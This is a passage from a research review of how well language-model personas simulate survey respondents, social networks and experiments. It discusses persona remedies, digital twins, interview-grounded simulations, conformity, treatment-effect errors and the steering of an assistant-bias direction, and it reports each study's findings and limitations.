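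Between the two rounds of the op-ed survey, real people crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. With the usual remedies, Qwen's simulated people did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. Because of this noise, a researcher who repeated a survey on simulated people would find about twice as much opinion change as there really was.

This trade-off doesn't hold for every model. On the same survey, Gemma's personas kept between 85% and 98% of human reliability under most of the remedies, but the remedies also reduced error less, from 2.64 for the plain persona to between 2.14 and 2.62. GPT's answers were at least as reliable as human ones for every type of persona. In all three models, the instruction to hold mixed views narrowed the gap between the parties but also made members of the same party more alike. For GPT, the standard deviation within a party fell from 0.41 to 0.33 of the human value.

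Retest reliability is a useful check on a simulation, provided that the goal is to match real people's reliability rather than to maximise it. People change their minds, so a simulated respondent who never does is unrealistic. Rewording the questions for the second round also helps, since a model may repeat its answers only because the prompt is identical. When Bang and colleagues reworded the questions, retest reliability fell for every type of persona.

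### Giving simulated people lasting peculiarities

One way to keep the differences between people stable is to invent some and write them into the prompt. Bang and colleagues do this with Latent-Predisposition Personas, which add invented differences to a demographic persona.

1. *Political engagement.* A quarter of the personas follow politics very closely, 35% follow it somewhat and 40% rarely do.
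2. *Values.* Each persona rates six values, such as tradition and security, as not very, somewhat or very important. The ratings are random and unrelated to party.
3. *Deviations from the party line.* For each issue, the researchers draw a random number z from a standard normal distribution. If z lies within ±0.4k, the persona's views are about the same as those of people who share its general politics. Up to ±1.2k they are "somewhat" more liberal or conservative, and beyond that "noticeably" so. The scale k is 1.6 for moderately engaged personas and 0.6 for unengaged ones, so the first group has ordinary views on 48% of issues and the second on only 19%. Highly engaged personas don't deviate at all, in line with Converse's account.
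4. *Sharpening.* The model's probability p for each answer becomes proportional to p^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% turn into about 97%, 3% and 0.2%, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer when asked again.
5. *Calibration.* As with the other methods, the researchers shift the answers until the totals match human percentages, either for the whole sample or for each party. They calculate these percentages from a separate half of the survey's respondents. The shift preserves the order of the personas, so those who leaned towards one end of the scale still do.

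They chose the settings using half of the op-ed survey and applied them to the other surveys and to Gemma, changing only the names of the issues. They compared all methods at 90% of human reliability to prevent noisy methods from looking good. The next table gives the correlation errors.

| Survey and model | New personas | Best other method | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-eds, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
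| Op-eds, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| GSS, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| GSS, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The new personas have the lowest error in all six comparisons, although for the spending survey the difference could be due to chance. They close about 18% to 66% of the gap between the best other method and a real sample. The length of the prompt doesn't explain the gain, because personas with invented hobbies and routines do much worse on the op-ed survey (an error of 2.10, versus 1.68 for the new personas at their chosen settings).

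One control tested how much the model itself contributes by shifting its answer probabilities by an amount corresponding to the deviations, without telling the model about them. For Qwen, this worked almost as well as the full method (1.74 compared with 1.65), so most of the improvement is a statistical correction that anyone could add afterwards. For Gemma, it barely helped (2.46 compared with 1.70), so Gemma must have combined the stated deviations with the rest of the persona in a way that the shift did not.

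In another control, the researchers stated how personas deviated from the party line on only three of the five issues in the op-ed survey (climate, banking and infrastructure). On the other two, Qwen's personas were about as predictable as plain demographic personas, with correlations 1.53 times the human value compared with 1.55. Qwen used the deviations it was given, but on issues without them, such as taxes, it still relied on party.

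GPT-6.1 Sol erred in the other direction by applying a stated deviation to every question about the issue, so correlations within issues were 2.05 times the human value. With calibration to the overall percentages, the new personas still did better than the plain ones (2.47 compared with 3.91), but with calibration to each party they did worse (2.22 compared with 1.91).

The new personas also overreacted less to persuasive messages. News-style framing about spending shifted real people's views on that spending by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It shifted the views of Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and those of its new personas by 0.39 to 0.48, which is still 3.8 to 4.7 times the human effect.

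The remedy makes a simulated public more realistic as a whole, but it doesn't make any individual member more accurate. Because the deviations are random, the simulated version of the farmer on the flood plain is as likely to be unusually conservative on climate as unusually liberal. Bang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using such a public in place of a survey. They also tested the remedy only in English and on US political questions, where opinions divide mainly by party.

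### Beyond American party politics

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, July 2026) applied the same test to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It used ten GSS questions and sixteen questions on values from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries for the latter survey.

The main comparison is with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On the General Social Survey (GSS), the models at best matched the table's accuracy. On the World Values Survey, they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest of the simple methods. These results show that an accuracy figure means little by itself. The comparison does favour the lookup table a little, because the table needs real people's answers to the same question, and researchers mostly simulate a survey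 when they don't have those answers.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also measured how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explains. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. These percentages don't measure how far apart the groups are. If a model gave every conservative one answer and every liberal the next answer on the scale, politics would explain all of the variation despite the small difference. The gaps between groups are more informative, and they were two to four times too large in the simulations. A company using the simulations to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. The larger models did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one, and often did worse.

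Adding demographics to a prompt may not even improve average accuracy. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without eight attributes of the respondent on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. The personas brought no clear overall gain. Accuracy changed little on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some underrepresented groups. The study used two small models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen3 4B, and the first is old, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

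Most of this work concerns Americans, but Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, built personas from the World Values Survey responses of 2,414 Turkish people, including their answers about values. In each test, 40 of these personas chose separately between a few options, and the most popular option received 69% of the choices on average. When Özkan asked the model directly for the distribution of choices in the population, the most popular option got 36%.

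This comparison is between two ways of using the same model, so it doesn't show which is closer to Turkish opinion. Other parts of the study do use human data. In three model families, answers from ordinary personas had 40% to 56% of the human standard deviation, while asking for the whole distribution produced too much spread, at 126% to 137%. Adding backstories to the personas reduced their spread further, to between 20% and 37%, and changing the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 had no effect. Bang and colleagues found that temperature did affect Qwen, but they applied settings of up to 4 directly to the answer probabilities.

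In one test, Özkan had the personas vote in a past national election without giving their party preference. The largest party received 88% of the simulated votes, although its real share was 42.6%. Özkan points out that the personas lacked the information that decides such votes, since supporters of quite different parties can give nearly identical answers about values. That explains why the model couldn't tell individual voters apart, but not why the total was so far off. If 43% of the people with a certain profile vote for a party, a model that draws votes with that probability will get the total right without any more information. To reach 88%, it has to pick the most likely party for nearly everyone. This makes a population uniform even if the model represents each person in as much detail as the prompt allows, so it is a different fault from condensing a person into too few traits.

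Experts also differ in ways that a label doesn't capture. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) compared seven language models with 277 professional philosophers and found that the models greatly reduce the disagreement among philosophers. The simulated philosophers' answers to unrelated questions were more strongly correlated than those of the real ones. Shi and Haupt attribute the reduced disagreement partly to "specialist effects", in which the models treat specialists in a field as if they held very similar views. According to Bang and colleagues, fine-tuning the models on preferences between answers helped only partly.

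By contrast, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports that simulated philosophers of science closely resemble real ones. Across 30 statements, the average agreement of simulated and real respondents differed by 8.9% for philosophers of science and 8.4% for physicists. This is compatible with the earlier result, because averages can match while the correlations between answers are wrong. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes the same combination for the World Values Survey, where models' answers agreed well with national averages but were correlated differently.

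### Does more information about a person help?

Each persona so far contains at most a few dozen facts. If the problem is that the model knows too little about each person, hundreds of facts should help. Researchers can test this with *digital twins*, simulations of particular people based on extensive personal data.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) studied people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. They created a digital twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt and having GPT-4.1 respond as that person. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article.

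Accuracy was 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation between people's answers and their twins', calculated for each outcome, shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins who do too.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
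| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model five hundred of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over giving it only their demographics, a difference that is not statistically significant. The correlation remained low, but it did improve, so the model was using some of the additional data. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulated twins' answers varied less than the real people's.

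Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely too much on demographics, because a twin's answers were closer to those of a purely demographic persona (an average distance of 0.132) than to those of the real person (0.252). But we should expect this pattern even from a forecaster that makes the best possible use of the prompt. Suppose that demographics explain 10% of the variance in an answer, and that everything in the prompt together explains 25%. The mean squared difference between the best prediction from demographics and the best prediction from the whole prompt is then 15% of the variance, while the mean squared error of the whole-prompt prediction is 75%. That prediction is closer to the demographic one simply because people are hard to predict, even though it doesn't stereotype them. The low correlation is also ambiguous, since a personality test may reveal little about whether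 someone would share a particular article.

In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the 500 answers with a summary a tenth as long, which gave scores and percentiles instead of individual responses. The twins did about as well with the summary. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with their short personality summaries. This could happen because the model reduces a person to a few scores, or because it uses every answer but the individual answers add nothing relevant to the new questions.

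### Two hours of interview

A better test uses information relevant to the questions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhood to their views on current issues. The same people filled in the GSS and a personality questionnaire, took part in economic games and experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later.

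The 2024 version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* became known for the claim that its simulations matched people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. In the revised version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, people gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, so even this baseline was 75% as accurate as people were at matching their own answers.

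Park and colleagues removed the target questions from the survey data in the prompt, along with GSS questions that closely overlapped with the interview, so that the model could not look up the answers. The table compares simulations based on demographics with those based on both interviews and surveys.

| GSS measure | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the person's own answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
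| Standard deviation (human = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variance captured by a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The demographic simulations were barely better than guessing the most common answer, and their answers correlated three times as strongly as people's did. The additional data considerably reduced both problems. The median reduction across eight measures of distortion was 53.5%.

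The retests allow a rough estimate of how much of the remaining distortion is just missing noise. On questions with ordered answers, people's two rounds correlated at 0.76. If a simulation removed the noise and nothing else, the standard deviation would fall to √0.76 = 0.87 of the human value, and the average correlation between questions would rise to 0.12 / 0.76 = 0.16. The simulated standard deviation is exactly 0.87, so the remaining loss of spread may be harmless. The simulated correlation is 0.21, however, so even these well-informed simulations seem to give too much weight to what a person's opinions have in common. (The 0.76 doesn't cover yes-or-no questions, which people answer more consistently, so noise probably explains slightly less than this.)

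The improvement depended heavily on what was being predicted. In economic games with real money, the average error was 0.29 with the additional data and 0.27 without it, while predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The simulated people also stayed closer to the choice that maximizes earnings than real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal more about how people see themselves than about how they act when money is at stake. By contrast, the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten GSS questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten.

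This probably explains much of the difference from the digital twins, which had to answer questions on mostly unrelated subjects. Park and colleagues repeated Peng and colleagues' comparisons on the GSS and got the opposite result for their best simulations. These agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 64% of the time. They also agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic simulation. Using a newer model may also have helped, although newer models aren't always less distorted. Given only demographics, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread in human answers, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 lost 30%.

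The amount of text mattered less than its relevance. Interviews alone gave 69.4% accuracy, and removing a random 80% of each transcript only reduced it to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries that kept the facts but dropped the person's own phrasing gave 68.7%. Choosing the questions carefully can also help. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2026) reports more human-like variety in simulated personality data after interviews designed with methods from psychological test construction.

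More data reduces the distortion when it is relevant to the question. This is some evidence against the idea that a model always discards what is individual about a person and keeps a few broad traits. When the interview mentions the flood plain, the model often seems to use that detail, but an average over 150 questions can't show how often it fails to. To find out, a researcher would have to pick out the cases where something in the interview contradicts the person's demographic profile and count how often the simulation follows the profile anyway.

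### What training on survey answers changes

Some of the error remains even when the prompt contains the necessary information. Given the interviews and surveys, the open model Qwen3.5-27B answered 69.0% of GSS questions correctly. After Park and colleagues trained it on other participants' data and answers, it answered 75.2% correctly from the same kind of information, and the training closed a median of 69.3% of the distortion gaps. Training it with demographics alone resulted in only 62.2% accuracy and closed 28% of the gaps. The untrained model therefore wasn't making full use of the information in its prompt. It may have condensed the information about each person too much, but it might equally have lacked information about how people answer these particular questions, which the training also provided.

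A smaller amount of training can correct the spread of answers by itself. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports experiments with four models and three large opinion surveys. The measure was the chance that two simulated answers to the same question from the same group are identical, divided by the same chance for real people. After training on about 3,000 human answers, the typical ratio was within 10% of the human value in all twelve combinations of model and survey. But this measure treats each question separately, so it would not detect simulated people whose opinions are too closely connected or change at random from one day to the next.

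Comparing simulated answers with real ones can't show what inside the model causes the distortion, however good the human data. The model might compress each person into a few directions in its activations, represent the person in detail but always choose the most likely answer, or have learned during assistant training to describe the typical member of a group. Any of these could produce the same inflated correlations. Distinguishing these explanations would require editing the model's representation of the simulated person, which neither Park and colleagues nor Bang and colleagues did.

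## Simulated groups, behaviour records and experiments

Researchers often don't need every simulated person to be accurate, because they may only want to know whether two groups differ, how a social network develops or whether a message changes minds. Errors about individuals can cancel out in such results, but they can also add up. If a model makes everyone ten points too favourable to a policy, the difference between Democrats and Republicans will still be right. If it makes Democrats ten points too favourable and Republicans ten points too hostile, the difference will be wrong by twenty points. The errors behind the exaggerated party gaps in simulated surveys run in opposite directions like this, so comparing the parties adds them together.

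### Errors that cancel when groups are compared

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured how much error cancels in comparisons between countries. Six language models answered 60 questions from international surveys as a randomly chosen person from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi split each model's error into three parts:

error = a + p + m

Here a is the error that all the models share and that is constant across countries, p is the error they share but that varies by country, and m is the error specific to one model. Together, a and p made up 58% of the variance in the errors, and a accounted for 65% of that shared variance. The constant error a cancels when one country's result is subtracted from another's.

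Comparing two countries reduces the error only modestly, because the comparison contains the remaining error of both. Averaging the six models leaves a + p, which has 58% of the original variance. Subtracting one country from another removes a but counts the variance of p twice. Since p has 21% of the original variance, the difference has about 42% if the two countries' errors are unrelated. The typical error should then fall by about 15%. The reported average error fell by 17%, from 19.9 to 16.6 percentage points.

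Researchers can also estimate the constant error from human data and subtract it. Zerhoudi estimated this error for each question using seven countries, and subtracting it reduced the average error in the other five countries from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the corrections for unrelated questions raised the average error to 24.6 points.

When there is no human data, checking where models disagree misses many of their errors, because models that share an error agree with each other. Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement. Among the remaining comparisons that the data could settle, 54.8% were more than ten points off, compared with 63.7% before the exclusion.

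These results have no bearing on whether models condense individuals. The prompts named only a country, so there was no individual to condense.

### Right individuals, wrong group

When people influence each other, a simulation can match each individual's behaviour and still get the group wrong. *Bias Cascade* (2026) proves this with an example in which two people each choose twice, and the second may learn what the first chose. On learning it, a human makes the same choice, while a simulated person makes the opposite one. If the first person picks each option half the time, so does the second, whether human or simulated, and each simulated individual looks accurate. But sharing the information makes the human pair agree and the simulated pair disagree.

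A simulated group can also match human group behaviour when its individual members don't behave like people. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Llama 4 agents played a repeated cooperation game on a network. Cooperation declined early and then levelled off, as it did among humans, but the individual agents adapted their decisions differently from people. A realistic group result is therefore weak evidence that the simulated individuals are realistic.

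### How a few sentences split a simulated network

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, show that a group result can depend strongly on how researchers turn survey answers into a persona. They rewrote each answer from respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies as a statement, such as "You are a strong Democrat". Respondents had also rated parties, politicians and organizations from 0 to 100. The researchers described each persona as loving anything its respondent rated 90 or higher and hating anything rated 10 or lower.

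Each simulated person, or agent, had an internal persona and a public biography. The persona was in every prompt for that agent, and no other agent saw it. The biography, of up to 140 characters, described a post's writer to other agents. In each run, 500 agents used a Twitter-like platform for 5,000 steps. An agent saw ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline or do nothing. After reposting a post, it saw the writer's biography and decided whether to follow them. In the main runs, half of the feed favoured posts from the opposing party.

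The researchers then removed three sets of statements, one after another. The agents always kept their ideology (for example, "slightly liberal"), their demographics, their interests and the national problems they considered most important. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, and three other models behaved similarly.

| Removed from the internal persona | Gap in warmth towards the two parties | Traits attributed to the parties | Ties between the parties |
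|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 points larger than in the survey | Good traits to their own party, bad ones to the other | Almost none |
| Loves and hates | About the same as in the survey | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Also party identity | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Largest increase; Republicans near a real rate |
| Also past vote | Smaller than in the survey | Less one-sided | Democrats also near that rate |

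The agents answered the questions about warmth and traits before they interacted, so they were already polarized as individuals. Interaction turned that polarization into a segregated network. In the second row, without the loves and hates, the agents matched real people's feelings about the parties, but their network was as divided as before, which the survey measure alone would not have shown.

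Removing the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect, possibly because of the platform's design. An agent's internal persona influences everything it does, but the agent sees another user's biography only after deciding to repost something by that user. By then, a partisan agent has probably already passed over posts from the other side.

The matches with real data don't show which persona is correct. If a measure starts too high and falls as the researchers remove information from the persona, it is likely to pass the human value at some point. The real rate in the table, 21.5% of ties, also comes from US legislators on Twitter, who are not typical users. Michailidis and colleagues found no version of the persona that matched all their benchmarks, and they recommend removing information to test how sensitive a conclusion is to it.

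They suggest that the underlying problem may be salience. A survey records where people stand on every issue, including those they rarely think about, and the persona turns each answer into a constant instruction. To test whether other interests would reduce the influence of politics, they told half the agents that they love soccer and the other half that they hate it. Political polarization didn't change. Division over soccer increased as the political statements disappeared, which fits the salience explanation, but it soon levelled off and stayed far below political division.

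This experiment changes the persona's text rather than the model's representation of the person. The outsized effect of party identity is compatible with the model reducing each person to a partisan. However, the loves and hates affected warmth, while party identity affected traits and following, which is slight evidence against that explanation. If the model had summarised each person as a single degree of partisanship, removing the loves and hates should have moderated all three. But traits and following were already about as one-sided as they could be, which may have hidden a small change.

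### Simulated people who give in too easily

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment on belief change, using 12 open models in place of people. The human participants had rated, from 0 to 4, how much they believed a statement about immigration or fuel. They then saw other people's ratings, had the chance to change their own, and chose whom to follow. The researchers simulated 341 of these participants over three rounds, using their demographics and Big Five traits, and showed each simulated participant what the real one had seen.

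They measured social influence as the correlation between how far the others' average was from a person's first rating and how far that rating then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for humans, between 0.34 and 0.55 for 11 of the 12 models, and −0.02 for the remaining model, Qwen3 4B. It was significantly higher than the human value in eight models.

A small excess of conformity can have large effects in a group because it builds up over rounds. Suppose everyone moves 20% of the way towards the group's average in each round. After five rounds, 33% of the original spread of opinion remains (0.8⁵). If everyone moves 40% of the way, only 8% remains (0.6⁵). In the experiment, errors couldn't build up because the models saw human ratings instead of each other's and started each round afresh.

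The measure may also overstate conformity. A person's first rating is subtracted in both quantities, so they can correlate even if nobody influences anybody. Someone who gives an unusually high first rating will be above the others' average and will probably give a lower rating next time. Simulated respondents often give unstable answers, and these models ran at a fairly high temperature of 1.2. Asking them to rate the statement again without seeing anyone else's ratings would show how much of the correlation is due to instability. The second prompt included each model's first rating and its reasons, which should have limited the problem.

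The simulated people's initial beliefs also differed from those of the real people. The highest correlation between a model's first ratings and those of the people it simulated was 0.31. The models that reason before answering were too sceptical, with an average rating of 1.45 compared with 2.25 for people. Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have recognized the false statements, which made up two-thirds of the total. If so, the models' own knowledge affected the answers they gave for people who didn't have it.

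Seven of the nine models with usable data chose to follow people whose ratings were further from their own first rating than humans did. Agents in the Twitter-like network did the opposite, following almost only members of their own party. So whether simulated people seek out similar others too much or too little depends on the setting, and probably on how prominent the shared trait is in the persona.

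Condensing a person into a fixed summary doesn't explain the conformity well, because a model that derived every answer from that summary should, if anything, make the person too hard to influence. The poor first ratings are compatible with condensing, but a persona with only demographics and five traits would produce them even without it.

### Societies without quarrels

Conversations between simulated people can also be too harmonious. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families talk in chatrooms, with each agent playing a different social role. Compared with messages in human chats, the agents' messages were more positive, expressed disagreement less often and were more alike. Topics from the first few messages also dominated the rest of the conversation.

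When the models invented the roles themselves, professionals made up 27% to 62% of the roles, depending on the model, compared with about 10% of workers worldwide. Farm workers and people in elementary occupations made up at most 6.4% of the roles, compared with 40% of workers worldwide. This imbalance resembles that of books, where professionals account for 52% of mentions of occupations. The mix of roles in a simulation can therefore misrepresent a population even before the simulated people interact.

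Bian and colleagues varied the number of participants from 2 to 32, using Llama 3.1 8B. The tone became steadily more positive above five participants, and messages from different agents became more alike in groups of more than four. They explain this as a feedback loop in which agents answer polite messages with even more polite ones. That is plausible, but larger groups differ in other ways too, so inserting some hostile messages without changing the group's size would be a more direct test.

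The human comparison is also limited. It consists of conversations between pairs of online workers who were asked to discuss a topic or get to know each other, so it can't show how positive a real group of 32 would be. The bias also varied between models. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was no more positive than people in one of the two human datasets.

A general preference for agreeable text would make agents alike however well the model represented each of them, so whether models condense individuals is largely irrelevant here. A more suggestive result is that agents often repeated themselves more when their roles came from short descriptions written by people than when the roles were invented. This might happen if agents kept returning to a few facts about themselves, but Bian and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the difference disappeared for debate topics.

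### Predicting what users actually did

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used records of what people did on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, whereas chats and surveys record what people say. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, covers three months of activity by 200 users, with 22 kinds of action such as watching, liking, buying and complaining to customer service. The models received a user's profile and history and predicted what the user did next.

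Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 11 models, scored 44.6 out of 100 overall. Three human annotators averaged 56.1 on a sample of the tasks, so the records contain usable evidence that the models did not use. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The models erred in a consistent direction. Real users took actions such as liking or buying less than 10% of the time, and models such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated the rate by 40% to 60%. Real customers were often angry in conversations with customer service, while simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive. Such errors don't average out over many users, so a company testing a new feature on simulated users would expect too many purchases and too few complaints.

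The simulated users were also too similar to one another relative to how much each one varied. The researchers measured how often each user took each of 19 actions, then divided the typical difference within one user's record by the typical difference between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones. At a ratio of 1, a user would differ from other users no more than from themselves at another time. The ratio alone can't show whether the models made users more alike or made each user less consistent. Only the first would suggest that the models had lost what distinguishes the users.

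One experiment tested whether the models use information about the individual. Given a user's own history, Qwen3-235B ranked a case where the user took an action above one where they didn't 67% of the time. This fell to 52% without a history and 49% with another user's history. Guessing would give 50%. A second model gave almost the same results. So the models used something specific to the individual.

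That could still be a short summary, such as "likes many videos and rarely buys". Increasing the available history from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens didn't consistently help. Either this kind of condensing or difficulty finding relevant events in a long text could explain that result. A stricter experiment would swap the histories of two users with the same overall habits. If the predictions stayed the same, the model would probably be using only the habits.

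### Realistic answers, wrong treatment effects

A simulated experiment has to predict how much an intervention changes people's answers, not just the answers themselves. This change is the average treatment effect, the average outcome with the intervention minus the average without it. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested such predictions on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and a task in which participants worked to have trees planted.

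The participants had been randomly assigned to a control group or to one of 11 interventions of three types:

- *Reasoning*, such as telling people how many climate scientists agree.
- *Imagined situations*, such as writing a letter to future generations.
- *Social norms*, such as describing how more and more people are taking action.

Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulated each participant from a profile with demographics, possessions, political views and an estimate of the scientific consensus. For people in an intervention group, the prompt also included the intervention. The researchers tried two additions. One showed the model the answers of six similar people. The other had the model reason from the person's values to their beliefs and norms, and then to their answers. All errors in the table are on a 100-point scale.

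| Method | Average error for individuals | Average error in treatment effects | Correlation between belief and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 | 0.39 |
| With six similar people | 22.8–25.0 | Higher in 8 of 9 comparisons | 0.49 |
| With reasoning from values | Mixed changes | 5.4–5.8 | 0.75 |
| Two ordinary regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 | not given |
| Real people | | | 0.11 |

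(The simulated correlations are for GPT-4o-mini.)

With the profile alone, the language models predicted individuals almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in treatment effects were twice as large. The comparison favours the regressions, because the researchers trained a separate one on human data from each intervention group, which gave them information about the effects they were predicting. Anyone with such data would have little need for a simulation. It would also help to know how large the errors would be if one predicted that no intervention had any effect.

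The comparison between prompts doesn't have this problem. Showing the models similar people made their predictions for individuals more accurate but their estimates of treatment effects less accurate. For the tree-planting task, Claude's error in estimating the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher who chose the prompt that best matched the control group's answers would therefore have got a worse estimate of the treatment effect. Across countries, the two types of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10). Two further climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between them.

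Li and Ji also report better estimates for interventions based on social norms than for those that ask people to imagine a situation. They suggest that text describes norms explicitly but can't give a model an experience such as writing to one's descendants. When they reversed the argument of the message about scientific consensus, GPT-4o-mini's predicted effect on belief fell, as it should. Its predictions for tree planting didn't consistently follow the argument in any of the three messages they edited.

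The simulated people also acted on their beliefs far more than real people did, even though the model predicted belief and action separately. Noise in the human measures is unlikely to explain the difference. Noise alone would lower a true correlation of 0.39 to 0.11 only if the measures had an extremely low average reliability of about 0.28 (0.11 / 0.39).

Li and Ji argue that the models partly infer behaviour from attitudes, and that this contributes to the errors in treatment effects. The models do link belief and action too strongly, but this doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. When the models reasoned from values, the link was by far the strongest, but the errors in treatment effects were the smallest. Telling GPT-4o-mini to treat attitudes and behaviour as independent increased its errors for tree planting by 2.3 to 3.4 points.

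A model that condensed each person into a general concern for the environment would produce this excessive link. A regression might also produce it, as with the personality questionnaires. The correlation between the two regressions' predictions would show how much of the 0.39 still needs explaining. Li and Ji say they didn't observe the models' internal representations, so their results are compatible with condensing but don't test whether it happens.

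### When the treatment changes the person

Random assignment in a real experiment makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. A simulated experiment can lose this comparability because the treatment is part of the prompt, and the model infers from the prompt what kind of person to simulate. For example, if a prompt offers a shopper an expensive watch, the model may simulate a richer shopper than it would if the watch were cheap. The simulation would then compare different people at different prices and underestimate how much a high price reduces demand.

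*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) reports that changing the treatment in a simulated experiment can also change the person being simulated, both in surveys and in longer conversations. It proposes checking for this with outcomes that the treatment can't affect. For example, if changing the price of a watch changes a simulated shopper's education, the model is no longer simulating the same person. Stating the relevant attributes in the persona reduced these shifts considerably and made the estimated effects more stable.

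Changing the persona causes a similar problem. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) finds that changing one attribute also shifts others that the persona doesn't specify. This can happen even when the simulated person correctly reports the changed attribute, so asking about that attribute isn't enough to check that nothing else changed.

Linked attributes inside the model could cause these shifts, as they may have when Holmov and colleagues steered user attributes. Neither study of simulated experiments shows this, because both infer the shifts from the simulated person's answers. Researchers could test it by reading the shopper's wealth from the model's activations at both prices, then steering the activations so that wealth is the same at each. If that changed the estimated effect of the price, the model's representation of the shopper would be causing part of the error.

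## Other explanations: assistant training and the wording of personas

A model could exaggerate party differences and understate individual ones without condensing anyone into a small summary. Four other explanations fit much of the same evidence, and each makes a prediction that the condensed-person account doesn't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| The model goes on acting as a helpful assistant | Everyone it plays is too polite and cooperative, and pushing it out of the assistant role helps |
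| Assistant training narrows its answers | The base version of the same model shows less distortion |
| The persona turns facts into instructions | The same facts in different words produce a different amount of distortion |
| A demographic label says too little about a person | No method does better with the same label, and relevant extra facts help |

If the model condenses each person into a general profile, it should instead ignore prompt details that don't fit that profile, and editing its representation of the person should change the distortion. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

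### Simulated users who act like assistants

Developers often test chatbots on simulated users. These tend to cooperate until the task is finished, while real users get confused or annoyed and leave. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* looks in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B for the source of this difference.

The researchers used 720 real conversations between people and chatbots, spread evenly over 24 kinds of task. The model wrote two reflections on each conversation, one as the user and one as the assistant. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, subtracting the assistant's activations from the user's should cancel out the topic and leave mostly the difference in role. The average difference is a direction v, and the researchers steered the model by replacing its activations x with

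x + α‖x‖ · v/‖v‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. At α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the activations themselves.

Steering had a large effect on style. The model wrote requests to an assistant without being told to act as a user, and another language model scored them from 1 to 5 for how brief, informal and sparing with information they were. Steering at α = 0.3 in one middle layer raised the average score from 1.51 to 3.76, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05.

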